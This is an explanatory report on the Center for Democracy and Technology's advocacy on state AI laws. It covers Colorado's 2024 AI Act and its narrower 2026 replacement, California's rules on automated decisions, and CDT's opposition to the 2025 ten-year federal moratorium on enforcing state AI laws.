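# The Center for Democracy and Technology on State AI Laws and Federal Preemption

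## What is CDT, and what does it mean for Congress to preempt state AI laws?

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) is a nonpartisan nonprofit in Washington, DC, that works on civil rights and civil liberties in digital technology. Founded in 1994, it covers subjects including online speech, privacy, encryption and government surveillance. Most of this work now involves AI. In CDT's *2023 Annual Report* (2024), its chief executive wrote that when people ask who at CDT works on AI, the answer is "Everyone." CDT then had almost 50 staff members, some of them in a Brussels office that follows European Union law.

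States, more than Congress, have written the US laws specifically about AI. CDT has worked to shape and strengthen some of those laws and has opposed federal attempts to block them. The dispute is about who should regulate AI and what protection people keep if Congress overrides the states.

### Money and people

CDT took in about $10.5 million in 2024, according to the unaudited figures in its *Financials*. Foundations gave 56% of that and corporations gave 24%, down from 29% the year before. Google and Meta were in the top band of donors, at $500,000 or more, in both years, and Amazon, Apple and Microsoft each gave at least $100,000. In 2024, OpenAI was in the band that starts at $50,000 and Anthropic in the band that starts at $10,000. Companies probably pay more than the corporate percentage shows, because CDT counts income from events separately (10% of the 2024 total) and sells sponsorships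 for its annual benefit, Tech Prom.

CDT states that its financial supporters have "no influence or control" over its projects or priorities. Its position on state AI laws gives this assurance some support. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) observe in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, that large technology companies have pushed for freedom from state regulation. CDT has argued against giving them that freedom. Donors could still affect an advocacy group in less visible ways, for instance by determining which subjects it has the money to pursue.

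Four people account for much of what CDT has said publicly on the subject, including Alexandra Reeve Givens, its president and chief executive, and Travis Hall, its director for state engagement. Givens told a House committee in January 2026 that AI innovation needs safeguards for civil rights, privacy and human dignity, according to CDT's *The India AI Impact Summit, New AI Developments, and More* (2026). Hall coordinates CDT's work in the state capitals. Before joining CDT, Hall oversaw policy development on AI and privacy at the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the federal agency that advises the president on telecommunications, according to *Dr. Travis Hall*, a profile from the Family Online Safety Institute.

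Matt Scherer was CDT's senior policy counsel for workers' rights and technology, and served on the task force Colorado set up to advise on its AI law. He is an employment lawyer who has represented both employers and employees, and he has since left CDT to become a fellow at a think tank that studies monopoly power, according to Open Markets Institute's *Matt Scherer*. Only the statements he made while at CDT are part of its record. Ariana Aboulafia, also a lawyer and a former public defender, leads CDT's project on disability rights in technology policy. Tech Policy Press' *Ariana Aboulafia* lists algorithmic bias in employment and health care among her subjects.

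### Automated decision systems

An automated decision system (ADS) is software that makes, or helps make, decisions about people. Some laws use the term "automated decision-making technology" (ADMT) instead.

A program that scores job applications is one example. A software company builds it by fitting a statistical model to the records of past applicants, including who got the job. An employer pays for access, feeds in each new application and gets back a number from 0 to 100. Its recruiter opens only the applications that score above 70. The software company is the developer, and the employer is the deployer because it uses the system on people.

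A low score from hiring software can eliminate an applicant before anyone reads the application, even if a human makes every hire. Legal definitions therefore tend to cover more than full automation. The 2025 bill that included a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws covered any computational process that issues "a score, classification, or recommendation" in order to "materially influence or replace human decision making." *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025) quotes this wording and calls it broad. The definition included processes derived from statistical modeling or data analytics, so a scoring formula much older than today's AI could qualify.

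Hiring is a consequential decision, meaning one that materially affects a person's access to work, housing, credit, education, health care, insurance or similar goods. If the employer whose records trained the model rarely hired people with gaps in their work history, the program may mark down applicants who took time off for an illness or a disability. This is algorithmic discrimination if it results in unlawful unequal treatment or impact. The developer knows what data went into the model and the deployer knows where it set the cut-off, but the applicant usually knows neither and may not know that a program was used.

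Older discrimination law doesn't fit this arrangement well. Courts typically find liability only after the discrimination has happened, and mostly against the employer or the landlord. Fu and Phillips-Robins point out that a third-party software supplier is harder to sue. Some newer state proposals, and Colorado's 2024 AI Act in its original form, put duties on developers and deployers before any harm occurs. A common duty is to complete an impact assessment, a documented review of a system's purpose, data, performance and risks.

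### How federal law displaces state law

The Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the Constitution makes federal law the supreme law of the land and binds state judges to it. Federal law can therefore displace state law, which is called preemption. In express preemption, Congress explicitly bars states by statute from making or enforcing certain rules. In conflict preemption, a court sets aside a state rule because nobody could obey both it and the federal law, or because it obstructs what Congress was trying to do, even if the federal statute doesn't mention state law. In field preemption, federal regulation is so thorough that courts infer Congress meant to leave no room for the states.

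When a federal law's wording is unclear, courts may apply a presumption against preemption, reading the law as leaving alone the states' traditional powers over health, safety and welfare unless displacing them was "the clear and manifest purpose of Congress." Frazier and Thierer note that lawyers disagree about whether the presumption applies once Congress has written an express preemption clause, so a state could not count on it. CDT's view is that a president cannot preempt state laws by executive order and that the question is one for Congress, as Hall told the *New York Times* in December 2025 in remarks that CDT reprinted in its newsletter.

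The effect of a preemptive law depends on what federal rules, if any, come with it. A federal floor sets a minimum and lets stricter state laws stand, while a federal ceiling displaces those stricter laws. A moratorium here means a ban on enforcing state AI laws for a fixed period, with or without a federal rule.

To illustrate the difference, suppose a state law requires employers who score applicants with software to tell them so in advance and to give each rejected applicant the main reasons for the score. The table is based on the assumption that a court would treat these two duties as separable.

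| What Congress does | Effect on the state law | What a rejected applicant in that state gets |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | It applies in full | Notice and reasons |
| Forbids employers to reveal how scoring software reaches its results, without mentioning state law (conflict preemption) | The duty to give reasons falls, since no employer could obey both laws | Notice |
| Requires notice everywhere and lets states add to it (floor) | It applies in full | Notice and reasons |
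| Requires notice everywhere and bars states from adding to it (ceiling, by express preemption) | The duty to give reasons falls | Notice, now under federal law |
| Bars states from enforcing rules on automated decision systems for ten years and requires nothing itself (moratorium, by express preemption) | The state can enforce neither duty until the ten years are up | Neither |

In a neighboring state that never passed a disclosure law, applicants would gain notice under either the floor or the ceiling. A ceiling therefore reduces protection for people in strict states and increases it for people in lax ones, and whether that trade is a good one depends on how high Congress sets the ceiling. Under the moratorium, applicants in the neighboring state gain no disclosure, and applicants in the first state lose the disclosure they had.

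The federal standards that have preempted state laws have varied in strictness. When states began to consider nutrition labels in the late 1980s, food manufacturers lobbied for a single national rule. Congress wrote a tough one and let states enforce it but not change it. On car emissions, Congress overrode state rules in 1967 but allowed California, which had regulated first, to seek a waiver. Within a month of Vermont's labeling rule for genetically modified food taking effect, a federal law replaced it with a far weaker standard. Fu and Phillips-Robins, who recount these cases, conclude that Congress does not typically preempt state laws without replacing them. They add that the Supreme Court has held that Congress may bar states from legislating in a field only if it also creates a federal scheme that regulates private actors.

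Frazier and Thierer, who defend the moratorium, read the history differently. They cite the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped multiple and discriminatory state taxes on electronic commerce without replacing them with a federal tax, and parts of the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which barred state rules that kept companies out of the market. Both are precedents for removing state rules and leaving a market mostly open. They are weaker precedents for removing a protective rule, since a tax on online sales does not protect buyers the way a notice might protect a job applicant.

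Their better argument is that a moratorium would not have left people without legal protection. The 2025 text exempted state requirements that applied equally to comparable systems without AI, and Frazier and Thierer expected ordinary civil rights and consumer protection statutes to survive. The invented state could try again by requiring every employer to give reasons for every rejection, whether a person or a program did the sorting. That would be a heavier burden on far more employers, and a legislature might well refuse to pass it. A general ban on discrimination also doesn't replace a duty specific to software, because an applicant who never learns of the score has little to bring to court.

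There is a respectable case for national rules on some parts of AI. Fu and Phillips-Robins start from a common principle in economics, that the most local government able to manage a problem and bear the full effects of its policy should handle it. By that test, building large general-purpose models is a good candidate for federal regulation, since a few firms with very high fixed costs sell much the same product across the country. Uses such as screening mortgage applications fall in areas where states have traditionally had the advantage. Most of the automated decisions CDT works on are uses of this kind, so an argument for federal rules on model developers needs further support before it applies to them.

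### How many AI laws the states pass

The usual count comes from the Center on Technology Policy at New York University (NYU), which publishes full-year figures each December. States enacted 107 AI laws in 2024 and 159 in 2025. By July 1, 2026, they had enacted another 109, compared with 121 at the same point a year earlier, according to *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026). The number of states enacting AI laws fell more sharply, from 39 to 29. Ten of the 21 states that had passed nothing, including California, were still in session, so the gap was likely to narrow. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, released its own survey of the year on December 1. Its announcement, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026), describes bipartisan interest in the subject.

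These totals are a poor measure of how much law a company that uses hiring software has to follow. Advocates of preemption often cite bills, and legislators introduced more than 1,000 in the first five months of 2025, mostly in the states, but most bills die. Many of those that pass have nothing to do with automated decisions. In 2024, 22 states acted against AI-made sexual imagery of children or of people who had not consented, 17 regulated AI in political advertising, and 16 set up bodies to study the technology. In 2026, the most common topic was companion chatbots, with 14 new laws. At least six laws restricted how health insurers use AI, which bears on consequential decisions, but Brennen also describes a "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination. The patchwork of state laws that industry objects to exists, but few of those laws cover automated decisions,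 the area where CDT has pressed hardest.

### Why CDT works in the states

CDT does not present state law as the ideal. In its newsletter of February 19, 2025, it wrote that the opportunities and risks of AI "demand a smart, effective strategy on the national level," and added that national action "isn't the only place where impactful AI policy is getting made." Its record on privacy fits this. Givens urged Congress in 2023 to pass a comprehensive federal privacy law, and the same newsletter linked to a piece titled "States are Letting us Down on Privacy."

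CDT says it looks to the states because Congress has not acted. In its June 26, 2025, newsletter, CDT wrote that "in the absence of Congressional action, states' efforts are necessary" to protect people from AI's harms, let them enjoy its benefits and build trust in it. In its August 19, 2025, newsletter, CDT called the states "laboratories of democracy," an old phrase for the idea that one state can try a policy while the others watch, and again tied this to congressional inaction.

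If Congress passed a good law, it would fill the gap, and the first reason would lose its force. The second reason, the value of experiment, would remain, perhaps for as long as the technology keeps changing. It favors a federal law that sets minimum standards and lets states go further, rather than one that bars states from exceeding its standards.

Some of CDT's work on state AI policy is less contentious than the fight over preemption suggests. Its staff reviewed dozens of 2024 state bills on how government agencies use AI, along with executive orders from 13 states and the District of Columbia. They cited New York's SB 7543 and Maryland's SB 818 as examples for other legislatures because both required impact assessments and strong reporting. CDT also wanted similar duties for private companies, and its first big opportunity came in Colorado.

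## What has CDT asked of Colorado's and California's rules on automated decisions?

In May 2024, Colorado enacted SB 24-205, the first broad state law on AI in consequential decisions. CDT liked much of it and pressed the state to make it stronger. Legislators delayed the law instead, and in May 2026 they replaced it with a narrower one, SB 26-189, before any of the original had taken effect.

### How Colorado's 2024 law would have worked

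Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* covered consequential decisions, including those about essential government services and legal services. An AI system was "high-risk" if it made such a decision or was a "substantial factor" in making it, meaning that its output helped in making the decision and was "capable of altering the outcome." If a manager relied on an AI system's score in rejecting an applicant, the score would meet this test even if the manager might have rejected the applicant anyway.

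Developers and deployers both had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Developers had to tell deployers about the system's training data, limitations and testing. Deployers had to run a risk management program and complete an impact assessment at least once a year. If a company met all of the law's requirements, a court would presume that it had used reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise.

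Before making a decision, an employer had to tell the applicant directly that it was using the system, and describe the system and its purpose in plain language. If it rejected the applicant, it had to give the principal reasons, explain how much the system had contributed, and identify the types and sources of data. The applicant could correct wrong data and appeal, with human review if technically feasible. Many employers with fewer than 50 staff were exempt from the risk program and the impact assessment, but still had these duties to applicants.

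Only the attorney general could enforce the law. An applicant who never received a notice could complain to that office but could not sue under the act.

### What CDT wanted changed

Scherer (2024) presented CDT's views to the state's AI task force on October 21, 2024, in *Transparency and Accountability in AI-Driven Decisions*. Scherer said CDT liked the broad definition of covered systems, the direct notice, the impact assessments, the rights to an explanation and a human appeal, and the attorney general's power to write rules.

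CDT objected to the duty of care and wanted a ban on selling or using discriminatory systems. Scherer argued that ordinary law prohibits discrimination whether or not anyone took care to prevent it, and that the Supreme Court decided 50 years ago that intent is not required. This is true of the main federal statute on employment discrimination, but not of every discrimination claim. Scherer thought a lower standard for software would send the wrong message, because one biased system could violate the rights of thousands or millions of people. But SB 24-205 left existing discrimination claims intact, so the lower standard applied only to the duties it created.

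Scherer called the required notice "very barebones." CDT wanted it to state what the system measures and how, why that is relevant to the decision, and what the software and the humans each do. For example, someone with a speech impairment would want to know in advance that a video interview program scores vocal intonation, so they could ask for another format. Scherer added that software vendors routinely give this information to prospective clients, which suggests providing it would not cost much.

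CDT also wanted explanations that people could act on when possible. Lenders already have to tell a rejected borrower what led to the denial, such as missed payments or high card balances, so the borrower can work on those. Scherer wanted the same for other automated decisions, and said that companies should not be allowed to use a system whose decisions they cannot explain in this way. This may be CDT's most demanding request, since it could rule out some complex models even if they were accurate and unbiased.

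Impact assessments under the 2024 law looked for discrimination, and CDT wanted them to also test validity, meaning whether a system measures what it is supposed to measure. Scherer cited a widely adopted tool for predicting sepsis that turned out to be only slightly more accurate than a coin flip. Researchers rarely get the access they need to discover such failures.

Finally, CDT asked for fewer loopholes, and for consumers and local district attorneys to be able to sue. It repeated its demands in an open letter with 12 other organizations, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). The Consumer Federation of America (2024) published the letter, which EPIC's *Advocacy groups call on Colorado lawmakers to strengthen the state's AI Act* (2024) dates to December 10.

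Under the proposal in the coalition's slides, *Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205) Coalition Letter*, a company that fixed a violation would escape liability only if the violation was inadvertent, affected fewer than 100 consumers and could not have been found through reasonable diligence. The coalition also objected to an exception that let a company refuse an appeal that was "not in the best interest of the consumer," arguing that consumers are usually better judges of that. It warned that many of the provisions industry wanted to cut were already compromises, and that reopening them would lead labor and consumer groups to seek stronger ones.

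### The problem of hidden systems

Most of these protections are useless to people who don't know that a company used software to evaluate them, a problem central to Scherer's argument. Companies have reasons to keep quiet about automated systems, such as avoiding scrutiny under civil rights law or, if the software doesn't work, embarrassment. If a law covers only software that dominates a decision, an employer can conclude that the law doesn't apply because the software's score is one factor among many, and disclose nothing. Rejected applicants can't challenge that conclusion because they don't know the software was used. Scherer said this gives companies "the unilateral ability to opt out" of the law.

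The evidence was New York City's hiring law, Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in 2023. It requires employers to commission a yearly bias audit of hiring software, publish the results and notify applicants, but only if the software effectively replaces human decision-making or outweighs every other factor in the decision.

The coalition's slides link to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study in which Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the required postings. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%).

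Scherer told the task force that companies had "almost totally ignored" the law. The study doesn't quite establish this, because some of the other employers may have used no covered software or may have decided, rightly or wrongly, that their software was exempt. The researchers could not tell these employers apart from those that were breaking the law, a problem they called "null compliance." The study is still good evidence for the central argument, since 155 investigators could not find out what an ordinary applicant would need to know.

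A broad definition reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Under SB 24-205, each company would still have decided for itself whether a score was "capable of altering" an outcome. The broad wording would have made it harder to conclude that a score was not, and CDT wanted private lawsuits partly so that companies would risk being sued if they decided wrongly.

### Objections from business and the governor

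Governor Jared Polis signed the 2024 law despite reservations about its effect on innovation, according to Rice's *SB 189*, a comparison of the two laws for the Future of Privacy Forum. In a letter described by Ray, Argento and colleagues in *Colorado's Landmark AI Legislation Would Create Significant Compliance Burden for Employers*, Polis urged legislators to amend the law before it took effect. One of his complaints was that it regulated the results of using AI regardless of intent. Polis and CDT therefore disagreed about what discrimination law normally does, and on employment Scherer's argument was stronger.

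Software companies thought the law covered too much. BSA (2024), a trade group, proposed a definition based on whether a system's intended purpose was to make a consequential decision. Under that definition, a vendor could avoid the law by saying its scores were only meant to inform a manager, as CDT feared.

The R Street Institute's *Colorado's AI law sparks regret* questioned whether such laws are technically feasible, arguing that models trained on massive datasets to generate the next most probable word are inherently biased. This objection is stronger against CDT's proposed ban than against SB 24-205, which required reasonable care rather than the removal of all bias. It is also mainly about text generators, whereas an employer that uses software to score applicants can at least compare the scores of different groups.

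CDT and four allies answered complaints about cost in a 2025 brief for legislators, *What You Need to Know About Colorado's AI Law*. They pointed out that the law exempted small businesses from risk assessments, made developers supply the information deployers needed, left enforcement to the attorney general, and gave companies a defense if they found and fixed their own violations. Companies would also have had almost two years to prepare. This argument is awkward in places, because the coalition had asked Colorado a few months earlier to narrow or remove several of the same features. In its FAQ on the law, which Longterm Wiki archives, CDT also calls the most common arguments against the law "unpersuasive."

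### Delay and replacement

The first serious attempt to rewrite the Colorado AI Act was SB 25-318, in the spring of 2025. It would have narrowed the law and materially reduced the burden on businesses, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Proposed amendments to the Colorado AI Act* (2025). The bill failed, as did a last-minute effort to postpone the law, KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers abandon special session effort to tweak AI law* (2025) reports.

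Polis called a special session that August. Before it began, Hall said that legislators "must reject attempts to remove any meaningful oversight," in a statement quoted in Route Fifty's *Colorado delays implementing first-in-the-nation AI law* (2025). Negotiators nearly reached a deal to make developers and deployers jointly liable for discrimination. Technology companies objected, the Colorado Chamber of Commerce warned of "higher legal risks for all businesses," and the deal collapsed. Legislators only delayed the start date, from February 1 to June 30, 2026. CDT and its allies had opposed any delay, arguing in their brief that it would reward companies for refusing to negotiate in good faith.

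A working group convened by Polis then drafted a replacement, and most of its proposals went into SB 26-189. By then Elon Musk's company xAI was suing to block the 2024 law. Polis signed SB 26-189 in May 2026.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026) does not list CDT among the speakers at the Senate committee's hearing on May 5. Its allies were divided. The ACLU of Colorado supported the bill, while Consumer Reports and Towards Justice, a Colorado legal nonprofit, asked for amendments. The Colorado AFL-CIO told PYMNTS that its coalition was "cautiously optimistic." All four had signed the 2024 letter with CDT, so that letter is weak evidence of what CDT thought of the compromise.

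### One applicant under the two laws

Suppose hiring software gives an applicant 55 out of 100, and a manager at a company with 200 employees follows the score and rejects the application. The table compares the 2024 law with the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*.

| | SB 24-205 (never took effect) | SB 26-189 (from January 1, 2027) |
|---|---|---|
| Test for coverage | The score could have altered the outcome | The score was more than a minimal factor and affected the outcome |
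| Before the decision | Direct notice, with the system's purpose and a plain-language description | Notice that the employer uses such software; a prominent posting or link is enough |
| After the rejection | Principal reasons, the score's contribution, and the types and sources of data | Within 30 days, a description of the decision and the software's role; product details and data sources on request |
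| Correction | Wrong personal data | Wrong personal data, but not the score itself |
| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
| Employer's internal duties | Reasonable care, a risk program and yearly impact assessments | Records kept for three years |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the violation |

The applicant's biggest loss is no longer being told the principal reasons for the rejection. Under the new law, the applicant learns that a score played a part but not necessarily what lowered it. The applicant can ask for the data and have a wrong employment date corrected. But if the software lowered the score because of a real gap in employment, there is no error to correct, and the employer doesn't have to disclose that the gap mattered.

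SB 26-189 defines human review better than the 2024 law, which didn't say what a review had to involve, so a second manager might have glanced at the same score and agreed with it. The new law requires the reviewer to have the training and authority to change the decision, to consider the available primary evidence and not to "default to the system output." But the employer can refuse a review that is not commercially reasonable.

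Both laws probably cover the score in this example, since SB 26-189 lists scoring and ranking among the ways software can affect an outcome. The case is harder if a manager claims that they read the application carefully and would have rejected it anyway. Under the new test, the employer could argue that the score made no difference and might then decide it owes the applicant no notice. The problem in New York is similar but more serious.

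### Which of CDT's demands survived

SB 26-189 meets few of CDT's demands. It has no ban on discriminatory systems, no test of validity and no requirement that explanations be actionable. Its advance notice is less detailed than the one Scherer called barebones. Consumers gain no new right to sue, and district attorneys cannot enforce the law's requirements. The law also drops the impact assessments and the broader definition, both of which CDT had praised. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) adds that many of the industries and organizations likely to use automated decisions are exempt.

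The result on discrimination is more mixed. The new law drops the duty of care and leaves discrimination to existing statutes, under which developers and deployers can both be liable according to their share of the fault. It states that using automated technology is no excuse for breaking those statutes. That provision partly answers Scherer's worry about a laxer standard for software, but companies no longer have to look for discrimination before someone complains.

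Some loopholes are gone, including the small-business exemption and the exception for appeals that a company thinks are not in the consumer's interest. The exemption for a "narrow procedural task," which CDT and its allies had criticized as undefined, no longer covers software that makes predictions about people. But companies can still withhold trade secrets, legal services are no longer covered, and the 60-day period for fixing violations, available until 2030, is much broader than the coalition wanted.

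The attorney general kept the power to write rules, which CDT had praised and which now matters more. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) asked the public how to interpret "materially influence," the phrase that determines what the new law covers. An interim draft of October 6 would presume such influence in some circumstances. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), Crenshaw asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for a narrower presumption and at least 12 months to comply, and complained that the state had published no estimate of the cost to businesses. The attorney general's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. The final rules are due by January 1, 2027. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's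 Not Enough* (2026) describes a proposed Federal Trade Commission policy statement that could complicate compliance.

### California's narrower test

California's rules on ADMT also start to apply on January 1, 2027. The state's privacy agency wrote them under the California Consumer Privacy Act, and they cover significant decisions only where the technology replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making (DLA Piper, 2026). Zweifel-Keegan (2026) calls the two states' thresholds "vastly different" in *A view from DC*.

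California's test resembles the New York standard that Scherer criticized in Colorado. If a manager reviews every score before deciding, an employer could conclude that the California rules don't apply and tell applicants nothing. Approving whatever the software recommends might not count as real human involvement, but an outsider would struggle to find out whether a manager was doing that.

In its slides, the coalition that CDT joined in Colorado offered the definition in another California law, AB 2885, as a better model than Colorado's own. AB 2885's definition of an automated decision system includes software that is used to "assist or replace" human judgment and that materially affects people. Under that wording, software that produces a score would be covered even if a manager made the final decision.

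Two California bills from 2025 also went further than the agency's rules. SB 7 would have restricted employers' use of automated systems to discipline or fire workers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October. AB 1018, which covered consequential decisions more broadly, did not reach a final vote that year.

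## Why did CDT oppose the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws?

On May 22, 2025, the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped every state from enforcing AI laws for ten years. CDT opposed this moratorium mainly because it would have suspended state protections without replacing them with federal ones. The provision changed several times in the Senate, and by late June CDT held that no version would be acceptable. The Senate removed it on July 1.

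### What the House bill banned

The moratorium, section 43201(c) of the House-passed bill, barred states and local governments from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. The provision just before it appropriated $500 million for the Department of Commerce to modernize its computer systems with commercial AI.

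The text exempted any provision whose violation carried a criminal penalty. It also exempted laws that met these conditions:

- The law's primary purpose and effect was to remove legal obstacles to AI, or to streamline procedures such as licensing and zoning in ways that helped people adopt it.
- The law put no substantive requirement on AI, such as a duty to document a system, unless federal law imposed the requirement or a general law applied it equally to comparable systems without AI.
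- Any fee or bond was reasonable, based on cost, and the same for comparable systems without AI.

The word "and" joined the conditions, so on a literal reading a law had to meet all of them. The table applies the text to Colorado's 2024 act and to a state ban on job discrimination that doesn't mention software.

| | Colorado's 2024 AI Act | General ban on job discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Does it regulate AI or automated decision systems? | Yes, by name | Disputed |
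| Is its main purpose to help AI spread? | No | No |
| Does it treat AI like comparable systems? | No | Yes |
| Could the state still enforce it? | No | Yes, if "regulating" AI means singling it out; on the broader literal reading, no |

*Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws* (Hendrix, 2025) collected comments from eight contributors the day after the House vote. Scherer, then at CDT, found it "hard to imagine how any law that touches on AI" could escape the moratorium. Scherer thought the definition of an automated decision system was broad enough to include software that helps schedule meetings or shipments. Scherer added that the text would stop states from enforcing even existing laws against such systems, though this might have been a drafting error.

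Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who supported the moratorium, agreed that it would block Colorado's act and welcomed that. But he thought the text set a simple test of whether a law singled out AI. A general ban on discrimination doesn't single out AI, so under that test the moratorium would never cover it and it would need no exemption.

Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) replied that a law can regulate something without singling it out, as a speed limit regulates trucks. On that reading, a discrimination statute would need the exemption but would fail its first condition, because legislators did not pass it to promote AI. Venzke also noted that the House had revised other parts of the provision but kept the "and".

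Chilson's reading is probably closer to what a court would have decided, because courts usually avoid interpretations that leave part of a statute without effect. The second condition expressly spares general laws, and on Venzke's reading it would spare almost none of them. But companies facing discrimination claims would have had every reason to argue for Venzke's reading. Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports added that some functions, such as automatically screening thousands of job applicants, may have no comparable version without AI. He expected courts to need years to settle how far the moratorium reached.

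### The case for a pause

Supporters of the moratorium mostly worried about the cost of complying with many different state rules. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) and other business associations told Senate leaders on June 9 that one state's rules affect people elsewhere, because companies prefer to sell a single national product and will design it to satisfy the states that regulate. Residents of a state that chose not to regulate could therefore get fewer or more limited AI services.

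That is a real cost, and some opponents of the moratorium acknowledged that uniform rules have benefits. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group that signed two letters against the moratorium with CDT, conceded that preemption would "in principle help to facilitate consistent rules" and simplify compliance.

The cost depends on how much the laws conflict. Ben Rossen, a lawyer at OpenAI, told a conference that the patchwork of state privacy laws was "not ideal" but had become "manageable" because the laws share concepts, according to IAPP, the privacy professionals' association. He doubted that AI laws would align as well and was most concerned about state rules for the most advanced models. But Brookman pointed out that state AI bills mostly covered specific uses, so many developers might not have to comply with any.

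Supporters also said a patchwork of state laws would hold the United States back in competing with China. The Consumer Technology Association (2025) called the moratorium essential to America's global leadership in AI and said it would give Congress room to write a national framework. This argument, like the general case for national rules, is stronger for large models than for hiring software, but the moratorium covered both.

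### Suspending rules without replacing them

Givens distinguished harmonizing rules from suspending them. Speaking at the same conference as Rossen, Givens called the moratorium a ten-year "free pass" and said that states must be able to protect their citizens "if people at the federal or harmonized level aren't doing so." This objection would weaken if Congress passed its own protections, and it leaves room for a common standard.

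CDT went somewhat further in the coalition letters it signed, which called for federal protections and for states to remain able to "lead." That sounds like a federal minimum that states could exceed, which would not give companies the single set of rules they wanted.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued, as he did in the article with Frazier, that general state laws would still protect people. Thierer also wanted Congress to follow the moratorium with a federal framework, according to MLex's *US Senate committee pitches AI law moratorium linked to state broadband funding*.

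The House text did not require Congress to write a federal AI law. Axios' *Civil rights groups urge Congress to oppose AI moratorium* (2025) reported in June that Congress was "nowhere near" passing comprehensive safeguards. A long moratorium might have made a federal law less likely, because companies that already had relief from state rules would have had less to gain from a compromise in Congress.

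### Civil rights enforcement

CDT warned that the moratorium could stop states from enforcing "even basic consumer protection and anti-fraud laws" when AI was involved (quoted in Reason, 2025). Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute replied in the same article that privacy, consumer protection and fraud laws would still apply. He was probably right about most of these general laws.

CDT and its allies had a better argument, which Rinehart's reply does not answer. In a May 19 letter, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), they wrote that without AI-specific rules it would often be "virtually impossible" to get enough information about a system to enforce general laws. That probably overstates the problem, since an attorney general investigating a complaint can usually demand records. But if the software is hidden from applicants, as Scherer had warned in Colorado,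 they may never file a complaint.

In a letter that CDT signed, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2025) gave the example of facial recognition, warning that untested systems could lead to false arrests. Colorado, Washington and Virginia had passed laws requiring independent tests or accuracy standards for the technology. Since these laws single out an AI technology, the moratorium would probably have made them unenforceable even on Chilson's narrow reading.

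Other claims in the letter were too strong. It said victims would have no redress against people who knowingly make fake intimate images of them, but the House text exempted criminal provisions. It also said the moratorium would extend to "any computerized system," but the definition covered only software that influences or replaces human decisions.

### People with disabilities

Aboulafia and Hall (2025), in *The Proposed AI Moratorium Will Harm People with Disabilities. Here’s How*, applied the argument to disabled people. They cited earlier CDT research that found automated hiring tools, such as video interviews and personality tests, are disproportionately likely to screen out disabled applicants. Facial recognition often fails for people with facial differences and for blind people, partly because the training data includes too few of them. Some schools use it in testing software, so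 a failure can keep a student from taking a test.

CDT's housing example shows how a system can disadvantage disabled people without any information about who is disabled. Some tenant-screening programs lower an applicant's score for medical debt. Disabled people are twice as likely as others to have past-due medical debt, so a landlord who relies on the score may reject them more often.

The moratorium would have left the Americans with Disabilities Act intact because it is a federal law. Aboulafia and Hall acknowledged that the ADA offers some recourse, but they considered state rules a vital addition. They pointed to Colorado's act and to an Illinois law, HB 3773, against discriminatory uses of AI in employment. Americans for Responsible Innovation thought the moratorium would "likely" void both.

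CDT's examples are good evidence that automated systems can harm disabled people, but weaker evidence of how much protection the moratorium would have removed. Several of the state measures CDT had in mind were still bills, and Colorado's act had not yet taken effect. The moratorium would mostly have blocked protections that states were about to provide.

### The broadband condition

In June, the Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Republican Ted Cruz, replaced the direct ban with a condition on federal money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program. BEAD pays states to extend internet service and had about $42 billion. According to *The AI Moratorium* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025), a later draft added $500 million to BEAD for states that agreed not to enforce their AI laws.

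Eric Null of CDT objected that states would have to choose between getting more communities online and protecting their residents from AI for ten years. Null wanted the two to "happen hand-in-hand." Null said the policy would be bad even if Congress narrowed it, and that AI companies in states that took the money would have no accountability under state or federal law. As with the letters, this last claim goes too far, because federal discrimination law would still have applied.

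Cruz answered that only the new $500 million carried the condition, so a state could decline that money and keep its laws, but opponents did not believe this. A Senate Commerce Committee (2025) press release criticizing the chair's bill argued that the wording put the whole $42 billion at risk. IAPP reported that the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, had asked the committee to clarify this. Later wording tied the condition to the new money, but critics still feared that a state that took some of it and then enforced an AI law could lose its earlier grants.

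Divided equally among 50 states, $500 million is $10 million each, while $42 billion is $840 million each. If Cruz was right, a large state with strong AI laws could have turned the money down and kept its laws, so the condition was a poor solution to the patchwork of state laws that supporters complained about. If the critics were right, few states could have afforded to refuse, so the condition was nearly as coercive as the House ban.

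Even some supporters of a moratorium disliked tying it to BEAD. In *Commerce Committee Should Be Wary of Tying State AI-Law Moratorium to BEAD* (2025), Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics welcomed a pause on state AI laws but warned that joining two unrelated policies could undermine innovation in both.

### The Byrd rule

The moratorium was linked to broadband largely because of Senate procedure. Congress was using budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority, without the 60 votes that most bills need in practice. Under the Byrd rule, senators can remove provisions that have no effect on the budget or only an incidental one.

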